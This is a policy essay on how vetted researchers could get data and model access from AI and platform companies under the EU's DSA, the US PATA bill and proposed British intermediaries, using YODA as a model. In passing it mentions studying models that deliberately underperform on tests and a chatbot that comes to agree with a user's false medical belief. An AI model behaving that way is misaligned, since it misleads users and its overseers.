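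A service can therefore approve every applicant quickly and still omit much of the data needed to study harm. X promises "appropriate volumes of data" in its plan but does not say how much that is. Researchers can check the official tools by scraping, which is how Bekavac and Palmieri found the gaps. However, X has promised only to remove its ban on scraping from its terms, and could still block scrapers technically.

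### Meta, TikTok and the courts

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, DW reported. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already improved its tools. TikTok argued that loosening its safeguards could conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

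More than a year later, these findings still appear to be unresolved. On November 30, 2026, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta resulting from the same set of findings, but the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* mentions only the reporting of illegal content and the handling of users' complaints. Three days later, the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. It has already accepted commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress on public data.

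Researchers can also go to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a nonprofit in Berlin, applied to X in April 2024 for data on political debate before Germany's next federal election. X refused that November. DRI sued in February 2025, and the court ruled that X should have granted access. Months later X refused to provide data for a study of Hungary's election, and a Berlin court held that DRI should have sued in Ireland. DRI won on appeal, but one of its researchers told WIRED that the group now has to consider whether suing over each refusal is worth the time.

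DRI's victories suggest that a legal right can overcome a refusal, at least for an organisation able to go to court. They also show that speed matters, because data on a campaign is much less useful to the public after people have voted.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The DSA has no category for AI chatbots. The Commission was able to designate ChatGPT as an online search engine because it can search the web, and the law defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

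OpenAI must comply with the extra duties within four months, by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Its EU company is based in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán should decide who gets vetted access. A researcher who applied at the start of January and waited the full 80 working days would get a decision around the end of April. Given the record so far, the first data could take much longer.

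Most conversations with ChatGPT don't have to involve a web search. Suppose a user asks which parties are standing in an election, and ChatGPT searches the web and cites three news sites. The user then asks which party would suit them best, and the model answers without searching. The first answer clearly comes from the search engine that the Commission designated, but it is less clear whether the second does.

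Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and that the designation does not seem to separate its functions. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated as a social network but not as a messaging service. That comparison favours OpenAI because it suggests a company can have one function inside the strictest tier and another outside it.

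Researchers could reply that Article 34 also requires a service to assess risks from its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat may be one. Even if it is not, they argue, the model's design affects the search answers, so a serious study of the search function has to look at the model too. Researchers could also point out that the Commission's announcement lists harm to minors and to users' mental well-being among the risks that OpenAI must assess. Those risks would be hard to assess properly without looking at the long personal conversations in which they seem most likely to arise.

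Google's AI Overviews are the closest precedent. Google submitted a special risk assessment before introducing them in Europe, according to MLex's *Google’s AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says*, so it treated an AI feature of its search engine as covered by the DSA. In its request, AlgorithmWatch asks how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read the summary. A researcher could similarly ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT's users open the sources it cites, and OpenAI could answer with statistics without sharing any conversations.

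Unlike AI Overviews, however, which are attached to a conventional search engine, ChatGPT's search function is attached to a chatbot. The precedent is therefore more helpful to researchers studying ChatGPT's search answers than to those studying its other conversations.

### The meaning of "data"

Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers access to "data", but neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, examined how companies have used the lack of a definition. She analysed the legal texts, the catalogues of available data that the delegated act requires services to publish, and ten company submissions to the Commission's consultation, which together covered 15 of the 25 services then designated.

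The companies generally wanted a narrow definition of "data". Amazon and Booking.com argued that it should cover only quantitative raw datasets, while X objected to giving out raw data. If regulators had accepted both views, researchers would have had access to very little. Meta argued that services should not have to create data they do not already hold, for instance by building new software to record what users do.

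The delegated act supports a broader interpretation. Its eleventh recital, part of the introductory text that guides how courts and regulators read the law, gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, including users' engagement histories, the results of experiments on users, records of changes to moderation, and internal documentation. In *Seeing in the dark*, Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) also argue for reading the DSA's access rules broadly.

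For ChatGPT, the recital would make available some valuable material that a paid API account doesn't provide. An internal report on how often the chatbot gave wrong voting information would count as documentation, as would the instructions OpenAI's staff use to decide which conversations to investigate. If OpenAI had tested two ways of citing news sites on different groups of users, a researcher could request the results.

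It is less clear whether "data" includes the model itself. The model's weights are data in the everyday sense, since they are numbers stored in files, but the recital's examples are all records or documents about a service, and the weights are what makes the service run. Article 40 also lets the Commission and the national coordinators require a service to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, but it does not extend that power to researchers. This separate provision would have been less necessary if "data" already included the algorithms. A researcher would also have to show that getting the weights was proportionate, which would be difficult if OpenAI could run the analysis and return the results.

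Running the model for a researcher raises Meta's objection about creating new data. A log of last month's conversations already exists, but someone has to run the model to produce scores from a new probe of its internal computations, or replies from a version the researcher has fine-tuned. A regulator could reasonably require OpenAI to calculate new statistics from old logs, since otherwise even AlgorithmWatch's simple question might go unanswered, but requiring it to run new experiments on the model would go much further.

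The following table gives the most likely position under Article 40(4), although no regulator or court has yet ruled on any of it.

| Material | Can a vetted researcher get it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries, cited sources and clicks | Probably | They record how the designated function works |
| Results of past experiments and internal documents about search | Probably | The delegated act names similar material |
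| Conversations without a web search | Uncertain | Ordinary chat may or may not be a "related system" |
| Training data | Uncertain | It affects search answers, but a request for all of it would be hard to justify |
| Results of new tests on the model | Doubtful | OpenAI could say that it need not create data |
| Weights, fine-tuning or a version without safeguards | Unlikely | The law grants data about a service, not control of its model |
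| Unreleased models | Very unlikely | They are not yet part of the service |

Access to the user logs in the first row would be a considerable gain for researchers. The EU has given the stronger power, access to the model itself, to its own officials under Article 92 of the AI Act.

The public data rule may help researchers study ChatGPT, even though its conversations are private and it has no public feed to download as X does. Anyone can put a question to ChatGPT and read the answer. If those answers count as publicly accessible, the decision against X suggests that OpenAI could not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from collecting them automatically. That would give researchers some of the protection of a safe harbour. OpenAI could reply that an answer written for one user is not public, and Bekavac and Palmieri note that the DSA does not define "publicly accessible".

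OpenAI's first data catalogue should give an early sign of how the company interprets the law. Other services' catalogues vary widely: Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly link to datasets and tools they already offered, while the fashion retailer Zalando lists much more, including experiments and moderation documents. Weller called the catalogues superficial and encouraged researchers to think about what data a service must be recording and request it, even if the service's existing tools do not offer it.

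## Who should vet the researchers and their projects

Coimisiún na Meán apparently accepted Goanta and Iamnitchi's research question but did not trust them with TikTok's data. It could just as easily have trusted the team and thought the project worthless. The word "vetting" covers four separate decisions:

1. Is the researcher trustworthy? This depends on who they are, who pays them, and whether they might misuse what they get.
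2. Is the project sound? The method has to be capable of answering the question.
3. Does the project need this material? A less sensitive log or a safer version of the model might do.
4. Are the safeguards adequate? Someone has to decide where the work happens and what can leave the building.

Vetting researchers and vetting their projects call for different skills. Suppose a computer scientist wants access to a model without safeguards, to measure how much it could help someone plan a cyberattack. Other computer scientists could judge the method, but they could not tell whether the applicant was working for a criminal group. A security agency could investigate the applicant, but might not notice that the experiment was too small to prove anything.

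A vetting body must also be independent of model owners, who could otherwise regain control over research by influencing the body's decisions. It must be independent of politicians too, because some researchers will want to study how a chatbot describes the government. It must decide on applications quickly enough that the results still matter. It must also keep its files secure, because an application to test a model's safeguards may explain how to break them.

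### PATA's two agencies

PATA would divide the work between the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, has promoted the idea since 2021, when PATA was only a discussion draft. Under that draft, platforms that disobeyed could have lost the protection of Section 230, the law that shields them from most lawsuits over what their users post. The first formal version, S. 5339, reached the U.S. Senate in December 2022, shortly before that Congress ended. Coons reintroduced the bill in June 2023 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The new text, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), dropped the Section 230 penalty and relied on the FTC for enforcement.

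Under the 2023 text, a researcher applies to the NSF, which reviews the project for scientific merit using published criteria. The NSF also decides, in consultation with the FTC, which data the project needs. The platform must be able to provide the data without undue burden, the request must be proportionate, and the researcher must have no other way to get the data. Researchers cannot get private messages between users, biometric information or precise locations.

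The FTC reviews the application for privacy and cybersecurity risks, then sets safeguards for both the platform and the researcher. These could include encryption, a log of everything the researcher types, or a secure physical or virtual room provided by the platform. Both sides may comment on the safeguards, and the platform may appeal the approval on limited grounds. The project cannot start until the researchers show that they can comply with the safeguards.

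An institutional review board, the committee that protects people who take part in research, must approve the project unless it is exempt or outside the board's authority. This would help protect users if a psychologist wanted to read their chatbot conversations. But a study of a model's weights usually involves no human participants, so it could go ahead without ethics review. The FTC would then examine its privacy and cybersecurity risks, but the bill does not require either agency to consider whether the experiment could help someone build a weapon. That question would often arise in research on models without safeguards, though it seldom does in social media research.

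Before researchers publish, the FTC checks that their analysis does not expose personal information or trade secrets. Unlike in Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the company would not have the final say on redactions. But the bill sets no deadline for this check or for the decision on the application, so an agency could delay an embarrassing study for months without rejecting it.

Several other provisions would suit AI research well:

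- Groups of researchers can apply together for a series of projects, whereas the DSA requires a separate application for each service.
- Researchers can keep enough information for others to repeat the study, even if they have to delete the rest.
- No government body may seek the data from the researcher, so police could not use a university as a back door to people's conversations.
- If a platform withholds approved data, the researcher or their institution can ask a court to order its release, without waiting for the FTC to act.

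PATA is weakest at checking whether the researcher is trustworthy. Applicants must belong to a US university or nonprofit and have no affiliation with a law enforcement or intelligence agency. Any organization covered by section 501(c) of the tax code counts as a nonprofit, including trade associations and some political groups. An economist at a technology lobby group could therefore meet this requirement, although the project would have to be noncommercial and in the public interest. Unlike the DSA, the bill does not require applicants to disclose who funds them. It relies more on punishment, since researchers who break the safeguards, even through negligence, may face civil or criminal enforcement.

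Nobody can challenge an approval or rejection in court. This would stop a company from delaying a project with years of litigation, but it would also leave a rejected researcher with little recourse. The agencies may not reject an application because of the researcher's political affiliation, race, sex or national origin, but they could still reject one because they disliked the research question.

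### What the newest version changes

The 2023 bill lapsed. Coons and the Republican Bill Cassidy introduced its successor, S. 3292, on December 1, 2025 (official record of the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025). David McCormick, another Republican, joined them in January 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, S. 3292 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

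The vetting scheme appears to have changed very little. PRIA's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, describes the same division of work between the NSF and the FTC, limits on who can apply, data exclusions and ban on judicial review. PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a similar summary, adds that the FTC would still review research before publication.

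The clearest change is to the bill's safe harbour for people who collect public information from platforms themselves. The 2023 version blocked civil claims and criminal liability. PRIA describes the new version as protection against lawsuits by platforms, and lists material it would not cover, such as genetic data and intimate images known to be nonconsensual. A 2025 U.S. Senate amendment that Coons drafted for another bill contains the same exclusions and blocks only claims by platforms, so he probably reused its wording. A narrower safe harbour may be easier to pass, but it would leave researchers more exposed to prosecution.

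### Why PATA would miss most chatbots

To count as a platform under PATA, a service must let people create accounts and share content that other users can see. Its main purposes must be to let users interact with one another's content and to show them advertisements. It must have had at least 50 million monthly users in the United States for most of the past year.

ChatGPT has so many users worldwide that it probably meets the last condition. But people mainly use it to interact with content the model generates, which they could do even if there were no other users. A feature for sharing conversations wouldn't change the service's main purpose. Companies that sell access to a model only through an API fit the definition even less, because the public may never visit their websites.

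Google and Meta, however, might have to share some data about their chatbots. The bill defines a platform as the company that operates a qualifying website or app, and Google operates YouTube while Meta operates Facebook. The NSF can approve requests for data a platform holds, which could include records of those companies' chatbots. But each project must study activity on a platform. A researcher might therefore get data on how Meta's chatbot replies to people inside Facebook, but probably not on how Gemini performs in a separate app. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products are chatbots, would probably not have to give researchers any data.

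A definition that reached model owners directly could read as follows:

> A model owner is a company that controls the weights of a general-purpose AI model and decides who may use or inspect it, if (a) at least 50 million people in the United States use the model each month, through the company's products or anyone else's, or (b) the company trained the model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

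The first condition keeps PATA's threshold but also counts people who use the model through other companies' software. The second uses the computing threshold from Illinois's SB 315. It would cover powerful models that the public cannot use, possibly including the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. Congress could add a revenue threshold, as Illinois did, to exempt universities and small companies.

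The bill would also have to allow projects that study a model's behaviour, safety or effects, not just activity on a platform. "Data and information" would have to include the results of running approved code on the model. Otherwise, owners could argue, as Meta did in Europe, that they do not have to create anything new.

The ban on private messages covers messages "between users", so it does not literally protect what someone tells a chatbot, which may be more intimate than anything they would write to a friend. But if Congress extended the ban to chatbot conversations, nobody could use the law to study delusions or self-harm. It would be better to allow this research, but only through remote queries or supervised reading.

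### Whether the NSF could do the job

The NSF has the right scientific experience. It handles roughly 40,000 funding proposals a year with the help of outside reviewers, so several hundred access requests would add little. It would have to adjust its standards, though. Grant reviewers rank good proposals against each other because money is scarce, whereas an access request should pass if it is good enough, regardless of how many other good requests arrive.

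Finding independent reviewers would be harder. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that built them, and many academics depend on those companies for computing power or credits. The NSF would need to know about these ties so that it didn't send a proposal from a company's critic to a reviewer hoping for a grant from that company.

The NSF's limited political independence is a more serious problem. *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) calls the NSF an independent agency. It is independent in that it sits outside the government departments, but the president appoints and can remove its director. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that did not match the new administration's priorities, including grants for research on misinformation, and its director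 resigned the same month. Under PATA the same agency could decide, with no appeal to a court, whether someone may study how often a chatbot gives voters false information.

The FTC is no safer from political pressure. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both of its Democratic commissioners, leaving only Republicans on the commission. PATA would let the FTC review research before publication, so it could influence the findings as well as the safeguards.

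Funding is also uncertain. For 2026 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half, although Congress rejected most of the cut. The 2023 text authorised whatever sums the scheme needed but did not guarantee any, and PolicySoup notes that S. 3292 specifies no amount either. The NSF might have to pay for access reviews by awarding fewer grants, which would make the scheme unpopular with the scientists it is supposed to help.

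### Regulators and safety institutes

A regulator can order a company to comply, and it already knows the law on privacy and confidentiality. European coordinators have these advantages but had approved no applications by mid-September 2026. None of the seven conditions they apply covers the project's scientific quality.

Leaving scientific quality out of the vetting has some merit, because a regulator that cannot reject a project as poor science has one less excuse for rejecting a question it dislikes. But each compelled project takes up the time of a company's engineers, which would be wasted on a study that could never answer its question. A light check for obvious flaws seems worthwhile, as long as scientists do it.

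A regulator may also have its own dispute with the company. If it is investigating OpenAI over children's safety, it might favour researchers who could strengthen its case, and companies would certainly suspect it of doing so. It might also delay a study that suggested its rules were not working.

AI safety institutes know far more about models. Britain's AI Security Institute has already worked with models that do not refuse requests, so it would be a good judge of safeguards, and perhaps of which applicants are too risky to admit.

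The institute would be a poor choice for the other decisions because it does its own research, so it would be judging its competitors' proposals. It also relies on companies' goodwill for much of its access. If it forced a company to admit a hostile critic, the company could retaliate by giving the institute less time with its next model.

International politics adds to the problem. In September 2026 the US government pressed for its own testers to see new models before the British institute did. If the institute cannot be sure of seeing an American model on time, it can hardly promise an outside researcher access to that model. Sexton thinks CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, already has too little money for its own testing.

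### Britain's plans for an intermediary

A new body could avoid some of these conflicts. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, examined the idea for online services in *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025), after taking evidence from researchers, companies and public bodies. The report gave the government three options.

The most modest option was to clarify existing law, for instance on when researchers may scrape public web pages. This would give them little new access to private data. The next option was to make companies set up their own systems for approving researchers and sharing data, with a regulator to enforce the duty. This would be quick for standard datasets, but the companies would do the vetting, as they do for public data under the DSA.

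Ofcom's remaining option was an independent intermediary between researchers and companies, which could take several forms:

| Type of intermediary | What it does | How it might work for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Approves researchers, who then use standard data that the company hosts | Statistics from user logs, or a fixed research version of a model |
| Notice to service | Takes requests for specific data and works through them with the company | A psychologist's request for conversations about self-harm |
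| Repository | Runs the access system itself, and may also store the data | A public research centre with approved samples of logs |

In Ofcom's outline of the "notice to service" type, the intermediary and the company could assess each proposal together and offer an alternative if they rejected it. The company's knowledge would be useful in the assessment, but if its agreement were required, it would regain the right to approve or deny projects. A law should let the company comment and leave the decision to the intermediary.

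A repository would carry a different risk for AI, because a central store of several companies' chatbot logs would attract thieves, and a store of their weights would attract them even more. Ofcom also describes a virtual version, in which the data stays with the companies and the intermediary runs the portal. This would be much safer for AI.

Ofcom found that intermediaries could build trust, settle disputes and open up sensitive data, but would be costly and complicated. It was unsure whether any existing authority had the skills to act as an intermediary. It also suggested that a technical body and a governance body could share the work, which would make it easier to give each vetting decision to people who understood it.

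The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on June 19, 2025, lets ministers create an access scheme for research on online safety, but does not oblige them to. The power covers the services that Ofcom regulates under the Online Safety Act, mainly social media, search and pornography. It might extend to a study of a chatbot's search answers, but almost certainly not to a study of whether a model deliberately does badly on tests.

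A year later ministers still had not published a plan. Orben, Dommett and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms*, complained of "little visible progress" and called for a legal right to request data, similar to the DSA's. They also proposed trusted intermediaries to approve researchers, coordinate requests and oversee secure access. They lead the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, which the public research programme Smart Data Research UK set up. Some of them would probably use the access they are asking for, so their paper is better evidence of what researchers need than of what access would cost companies.

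Smart Data Research UK's *Final report* (2026), which the taskforce published that September, describes an independent intermediary, created by law, as its most significant proposal. Boutopoulou, the lead author, says the intermediary should be set up in stages, starting with the legal and governance arrangements. Its funding, management and technical design are undecided, so nobody can yet say how independent it would be. The government was preparing a consultation on researcher access when she wrote.

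### How Yale vets requests for clinical trial data

Medicine already has a working intermediary between companies and outside researchers, the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project. Drug companies hold detailed records of the patients in their clinical trials, which outside scientists want to reanalyse to check claims about safety and effectiveness. The companies worry about patients' privacy, trade secrets and bad research, and AI companies have similar worries. YODA began in 2011 as a partnership with the device maker Medtronic, and in 2014 it started handling requests for Johnson & Johnson's trial data.

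The YODA project requires full authority over who gets the data. Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's drug business, confirms that the project makes the final decision on every request. The companies joined voluntarily, so the access is not compelled, but by joining they gave up the right to approve or deny individual requests.

*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes how the project reviews requests for data. The researcher submits a proposal, and several clinical scientists review it without knowing who wrote or funded it. They ask whether the purpose is clear, whether the work would add to scientific knowledge, and whether the requested data could answer the question. They do not examine every statistical detail. If they cannot tell whether a proposal has merit, the project consults its steering committee and other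 outside experts, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*.

The company also sees the proposal, with the researcher's name removed. It checks whether the data exists and can be made anonymous, and whether anyone at the company is already doing similar work. In one case, a researcher wanted to know why some cancer patients were excluded from trials. The company warned that the reason was often missing from its records, and the researcher went ahead anyway. An AI company could give similar advice, such as a warning that its logs do not include users' ages, but have no power to block the project.

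Once YODA approves a request, the researcher's institution signs an agreement to keep the data confidential and use it only for the stated purpose. Johnson & Johnson's data stays on a secure platform, and researchers cannot normally download it. YODA publishes the approved proposals, its reviews, the company's comments, and how many requests it has approved and rejected. A similar register could show whether AI companies filter out unwelcome research. PATA's annual report to Congress would list only approved projects.

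By August 2018, YODA had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson data:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Approved | 90 |
| Withdrawn or closed | 8 |
| Under review | 2 |
| Rejected | 0 |

Reviewers asked for changes to 36 of the 100 proposals. Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* reports that YODA had approved 433 complete proposals by November 2024, though Clinical Leader (2025) gives 431 for January 2025.

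These figures don't necessarily mean that the reviewers approve everything, because asking for changes is often more sensible than rejecting a proposal, and people with hopeless ideas may not bother to apply. At least some of the approved work could have been awkward for companies, since 24 of the 100 requests aimed to check earlier findings on whether treatments were safe or effective. Ross and colleagues include employees of Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic, so the article is not a neutral assessment. Still, it reports no case in which a researcher passed the data on to anyone else.

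The more important refusals happened before anyone submitted a full request. Researchers had asked whether data was available from 207 trials that were not on YODA's list, and for 83 of them (40%) it was not. Some trials were still running or had only recently finished, some were of a type the agreement did not cover, and for others a partner company would not share the data. The approval rate is therefore high partly because the agreement limited what researchers could request. An AI law with an excellent vetting body could have a similarly high approval rate and still not give researchers access to logs or unreleased models.

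Access did not always lead to a publication either. Of the 82 projects that had received data by August 2018, 11 had produced a publication and 19 had stopped, usually because the researchers lacked time or statistical skill. Many of the others had not had long to finish. *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* cites a later estimate that 16.8% of YODA requests led to a publication, compared with 18.6% and 6.5% at two similar schemes. Johnson & Johnson counts 154 publications by November 2024, but one project can produce several.

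YODA's industry partners paid the whole cost, which gave them some influence even if they never interfered with a decision. Medtronic's partnership ended in 2015, after more than a year without new requests. A law could instead require model owners to pay a fee, so that they could not withdraw the money or leave the scheme after a decision they disliked.

### Dividing the decisions

YODA's anonymous review works well for judging scientific merit, because it gives famous professors no advantage and doesn't penalize known critics of the company. But nobody can decide whether an applicant is trustworthy without knowing who they are. Different people should therefore make the two decisions, or the reviewers should learn who the applicant is only after they have judged the science.

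The following ratings are rough, and they assume that the intermediary has secure funding and fixed terms for its leaders.

| Vetting body | Expertise | Independence from companies | Independence from politics | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science agency | Strong on science, weaker on security | Good, if reviewers disclose their ties | Weak in the US at present | Untested for access requests | Moderate |
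| Regulator | Strong on law, weaker on science | Good | Varies by country | Slow so far in the EU | Moderate |
| AI safety institute | Strong on models and safeguards | Weak while its own access is voluntary | Weak | Possibly fast | Strong |
| Independent intermediary | Depends on whom it can hire | Good, if companies cannot withdraw funding | Good, if ministers cannot dismiss its leaders | Possibly fast | Has to be built |

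An independent intermediary looks like the best body to judge whether a project is sound and needs the material it requests. When researchers request log statistics or model outputs, it could also approve ordinary applicants and set standard safeguards. For a model without safeguards or a dangerous unreleased one, it could ask a safety institute to check the applicant and the security arrangements. A regulator would then make the owner comply but would have no say over the science.

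When the work is divided, each extra body can delay or reject a good project. If four bodies each approve 90% of good projects and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 66% of good projects would pass all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The law could reduce these losses by letting researchers correct their applications, as YODA does. It could also set a single deadline for the whole process and reserve the security check for projects that involve real danger.

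This would be harder in the United States than in Britain, where ministers already have a power they could use. If Congress preferred to add AI to PATA rather than create a new institution, it could at least set a deadline for the FTC's check before publication and let courts review rejections. It could also let the NSF contract the reviews out to a university-based panel like YODA, whose members the president could not remove.

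### Who is shut out

PATA's affiliation rule would exclude most journalists from private data. A reporter at a nonprofit newsroom might qualify, but one at a commercial newspaper would not, however good the project. Some caution is reasonable, since a newspaper makes money from its stories and usually has no ethics board. But newspapers also uncover company misconduct, and few academics have a reporter's experience of doing that.

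The bill's safe harbour would help journalists collect public information by scraping or with special research accounts, but only on platforms as PATA defines them. Coons's separate amendment is similarly limited to services that are mainly forums for users' content. A reporter who wanted to put thousands of questions to a chatbot would benefit from such protection, but both texts would need to define the services they cover more widely to provide it.

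Eligibility would depend on where researchers work rather than on their citizenship, so a Dutch citizen at an American university could apply but an American at a Dutch university could not. This rule would make it easier for US authorities to punish a researcher who leaked data. But companies' models are used worldwide, and an American team may not notice that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Romanian. Foreign scholars could help an American partner design a study, but they could not see the data, because the bill forbids approved researchers to share it with anyone else. The DSA, by contrast, accepts researchers from outside the EU.

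Either law would exclude people with no institution from the vetted route, although many useful tests of AI models come from hobbyists and independent security researchers. An intermediary could let them apply through a host organisation that took responsibility for their conduct. It could also provide the secure computers, so that a small charity would not have to build its own.

Researchers who are formally eligible may still be unable to get access or use it. Ofcom warns that strict entry requirements could exclude smaller organisations, and Boutopoulou notes that charities and independent researchers often lack the lawyers and technical staff that large universities have. Her report recommends training and, eventually, a legal defence fund for researchers whom platforms threaten. YODA did not require applicants to include a statistician, but some researchers it admitted gave up because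 they could not do the analysis on its secure platform. An AI scheme that admits small teams should therefore pay for someone to help them use it.

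## What the owner may still refuse

Suppose a team at an American university wants to know whether ChatGPT becomes more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs as a conversation gets longer. A user might insist that a prescribed medicine is poison, and the chatbot might correct this at first but agree 80 messages later. The team needs a sample of long conversations from OpenAI's user logs to find out how often this happens. It also wants to test the next version of the model before release to see whether the problem is getting worse.

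OpenAI could have good reasons to object to parts of this project, and a law that ignored those reasons would put private conversations and the company's newest model at risk. But if OpenAI could reject the whole project, it would keep its right to approve or deny projects, and the law would change little. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which objections to allow.

### Refusing a question or a method

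OpenAI might turn the team down because the answer could embarrass the company, or because the team's program would copy sentences out of private conversations. The second objection is to the method rather than the question, so the team could deal with it by rewriting the program.

In the Dailymotion pilot that Beers and Toner describe, the company reviewed the topic and the code together. An owner that reviews both together can reject a proposal without revealing which part it objects to.

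Under a backstop, a vetting body would decide whether the question deserved an answer, but the owner could still read the team's code and object to what it would do. For example, the program might find users who repeat a false claim, and return each claim along with the number of messages before ChatGPT agreed. One user might claim that a named neighbour is poisoning their dog, which could identify the user. If OpenAI objected, the team could still answer its question by returning only the share of users with whom ChatGPT had agreed after 10, 50 and 100 messages, and leaving out any group of fewer than 50 people.

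An owner that rejects every method has in effect rejected the question, so the law should make it name a method it would accept. Sometimes the answer itself is dangerous, for instance if a researcher asks which prompt best gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Better code would not make that answer safe to publish. The vetting body might have to restrict or reject the project, but it could do so without giving the owner a veto.

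The owner should also have to raise any objections before the code runs on real data. In OpenMined's tutorial, the owner sees the result before releasing it, so an owner could block an unwelcome result by calling it a privacy leak. Someone still has to check the output for private information, but the vetting body could do that. It might also have to review the code if the researchers had hidden it from the owner.

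### What the team gets voluntarily

When access is voluntary, OpenAI makes every decision. The team could use the $1,000 in credits from OpenAI's researcher programme to run scripted conversations in which an invented user keeps repeating a false belief.

Long conversations use up credits quickly because the model processes the whole conversation again for each reply. If each exchange adds 300 tokens (words and parts of words), a conversation of 10 exchanges takes 16,500 tokens in total, while one of 100 exchanges takes about 1.5 million. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, with no discount for repeated text, $1,000 would pay for about 330 of the longer conversations.

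Access to the current model is enough for a modest study of how it treats invented users, who may behave differently from real ones. OpenAI could refuse to share the logs and the unreleased version for any reason, and the team could not appeal.

### Grounds of appeal under PATA

If Congress extended PATA to AI models, the NSF would approve the team's question and decide which data it needed, and the FTC would set the safeguards. Under the U.S. Senate bill of 2023, OpenAI could then appeal to the same two agencies on three grounds:

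1. It cannot provide the data.
2. Access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in users' privacy.
3. The FTC's safeguards are not sufficient to protect the data.

All of these concern the method. OpenAI could not appeal on the grounds that it thought the question was hostile or that the answer might help someone suing the company.

OpenAI could reasonably say that it cannot provide conversations it has already deleted. It would have more trouble showing that a program that returns only percentages endangers users' privacy. Its best argument would be against giving access to the unreleased model, because anyone who stole the team's login could reach a system that even paying customers cannot use. The FTC could respond by keeping the model on OpenAI's servers and making the team work in a supervised room.

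Owners cannot appeal on the grounds of trade secrets or cost, because the agencies consider both at other stages. Since testing an unreleased model could reveal some trade secrets, a version for AI should probably let owners raise them earlier, but only to change how researchers get access.

The bill would also protect platforms that comply with it from lawsuits based solely on their release of approved data, so an owner such as OpenAI could not refuse by citing the risk that its users would sue.

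An owner could still stall, because the 2023 text sets no deadline for ruling on an appeal and has no rule on whether the platform must provide the data in the meantime. The bill also covers only data that researchers cannot get elsewhere, so OpenAI could publish a small, tidy sample of conversations and argue that the team should use that.

Courts could not review whether the project qualifies, but the bill does not expressly stop them from reviewing which data the project needs. If the team sued for missing data, OpenAI might argue in its defence that the court can review that need.

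Once the research had started, OpenAI could cut off the team only if it reasonably believed that the researchers had broken the safeguards. It would have to tell the FTC in writing, and the FTC would promptly review the decision, but the team would be locked out during the review. A separate clause lets platforms continue to respond to "malicious or deceptive activities". An automated filter could easily flag the team's scripts as deceptive, because the researchers are pretending to believe things that are false. A law for AI models should therefore state that approved tests do not count as malicious or deceptive.

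The team would probably get statistics from the logs. It could also get test results from the unreleased version if Congress widened the bill's definition of data to include them.

S. 3292, the current version of the bill, appears to keep a right of appeal. According to PRIA's summary, platforms could appeal or explain why a request is infeasible, and would have to notify the FTC when they restricted access. The summary does not list the grounds of appeal, so the sponsors may have changed them.

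### Amendment requests under the DSA

Under the DSA, Coimisiún na Meán would decide on the team's application. If it sent OpenAI a reasoned request, OpenAI could ask for an amendment for only two reasons, according to *Art. 40 DSA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the article. The first is that OpenAI does not have access to the data. The second is that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets".

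According to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an amendment request from OpenAI would have to propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would be "appropriate and sufficient" for the purpose, so OpenAI could not use one simply to refuse. The average rate at which ChatGPT agrees with false claims across all conversations would not be sufficient, because the team needs to know how the rate changes with conversation length. Separate rates for each stage of a conversation might be sufficient.

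Some research needs more than statistics. Annabell points out that the narrow definition of "data" that companies prefer does not suit scholars who read material closely. The team might have to read whole conversations to learn how ChatGPT moves from correcting a user to agreeing with them. The regulator could let the team read them on a protected server.

The delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025), sets out what the regulator must consider when it rules on an amendment request. If OpenAI said it did not have the data, the regulator would ask why, and whether the problem was temporary. If OpenAI claimed that access would create a vulnerability, the regulator would consider the evidence, how likely and severe the harm was, and how far the terms of access already reduced the risk.

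According to the act's introductory text, commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal, but they may change the means of access. This nearly writes the distinction between questions and methods into law. OpenAI could ask for a more secure server to protect its trade secrets, but the regulator would not have to abandon the research because of them.

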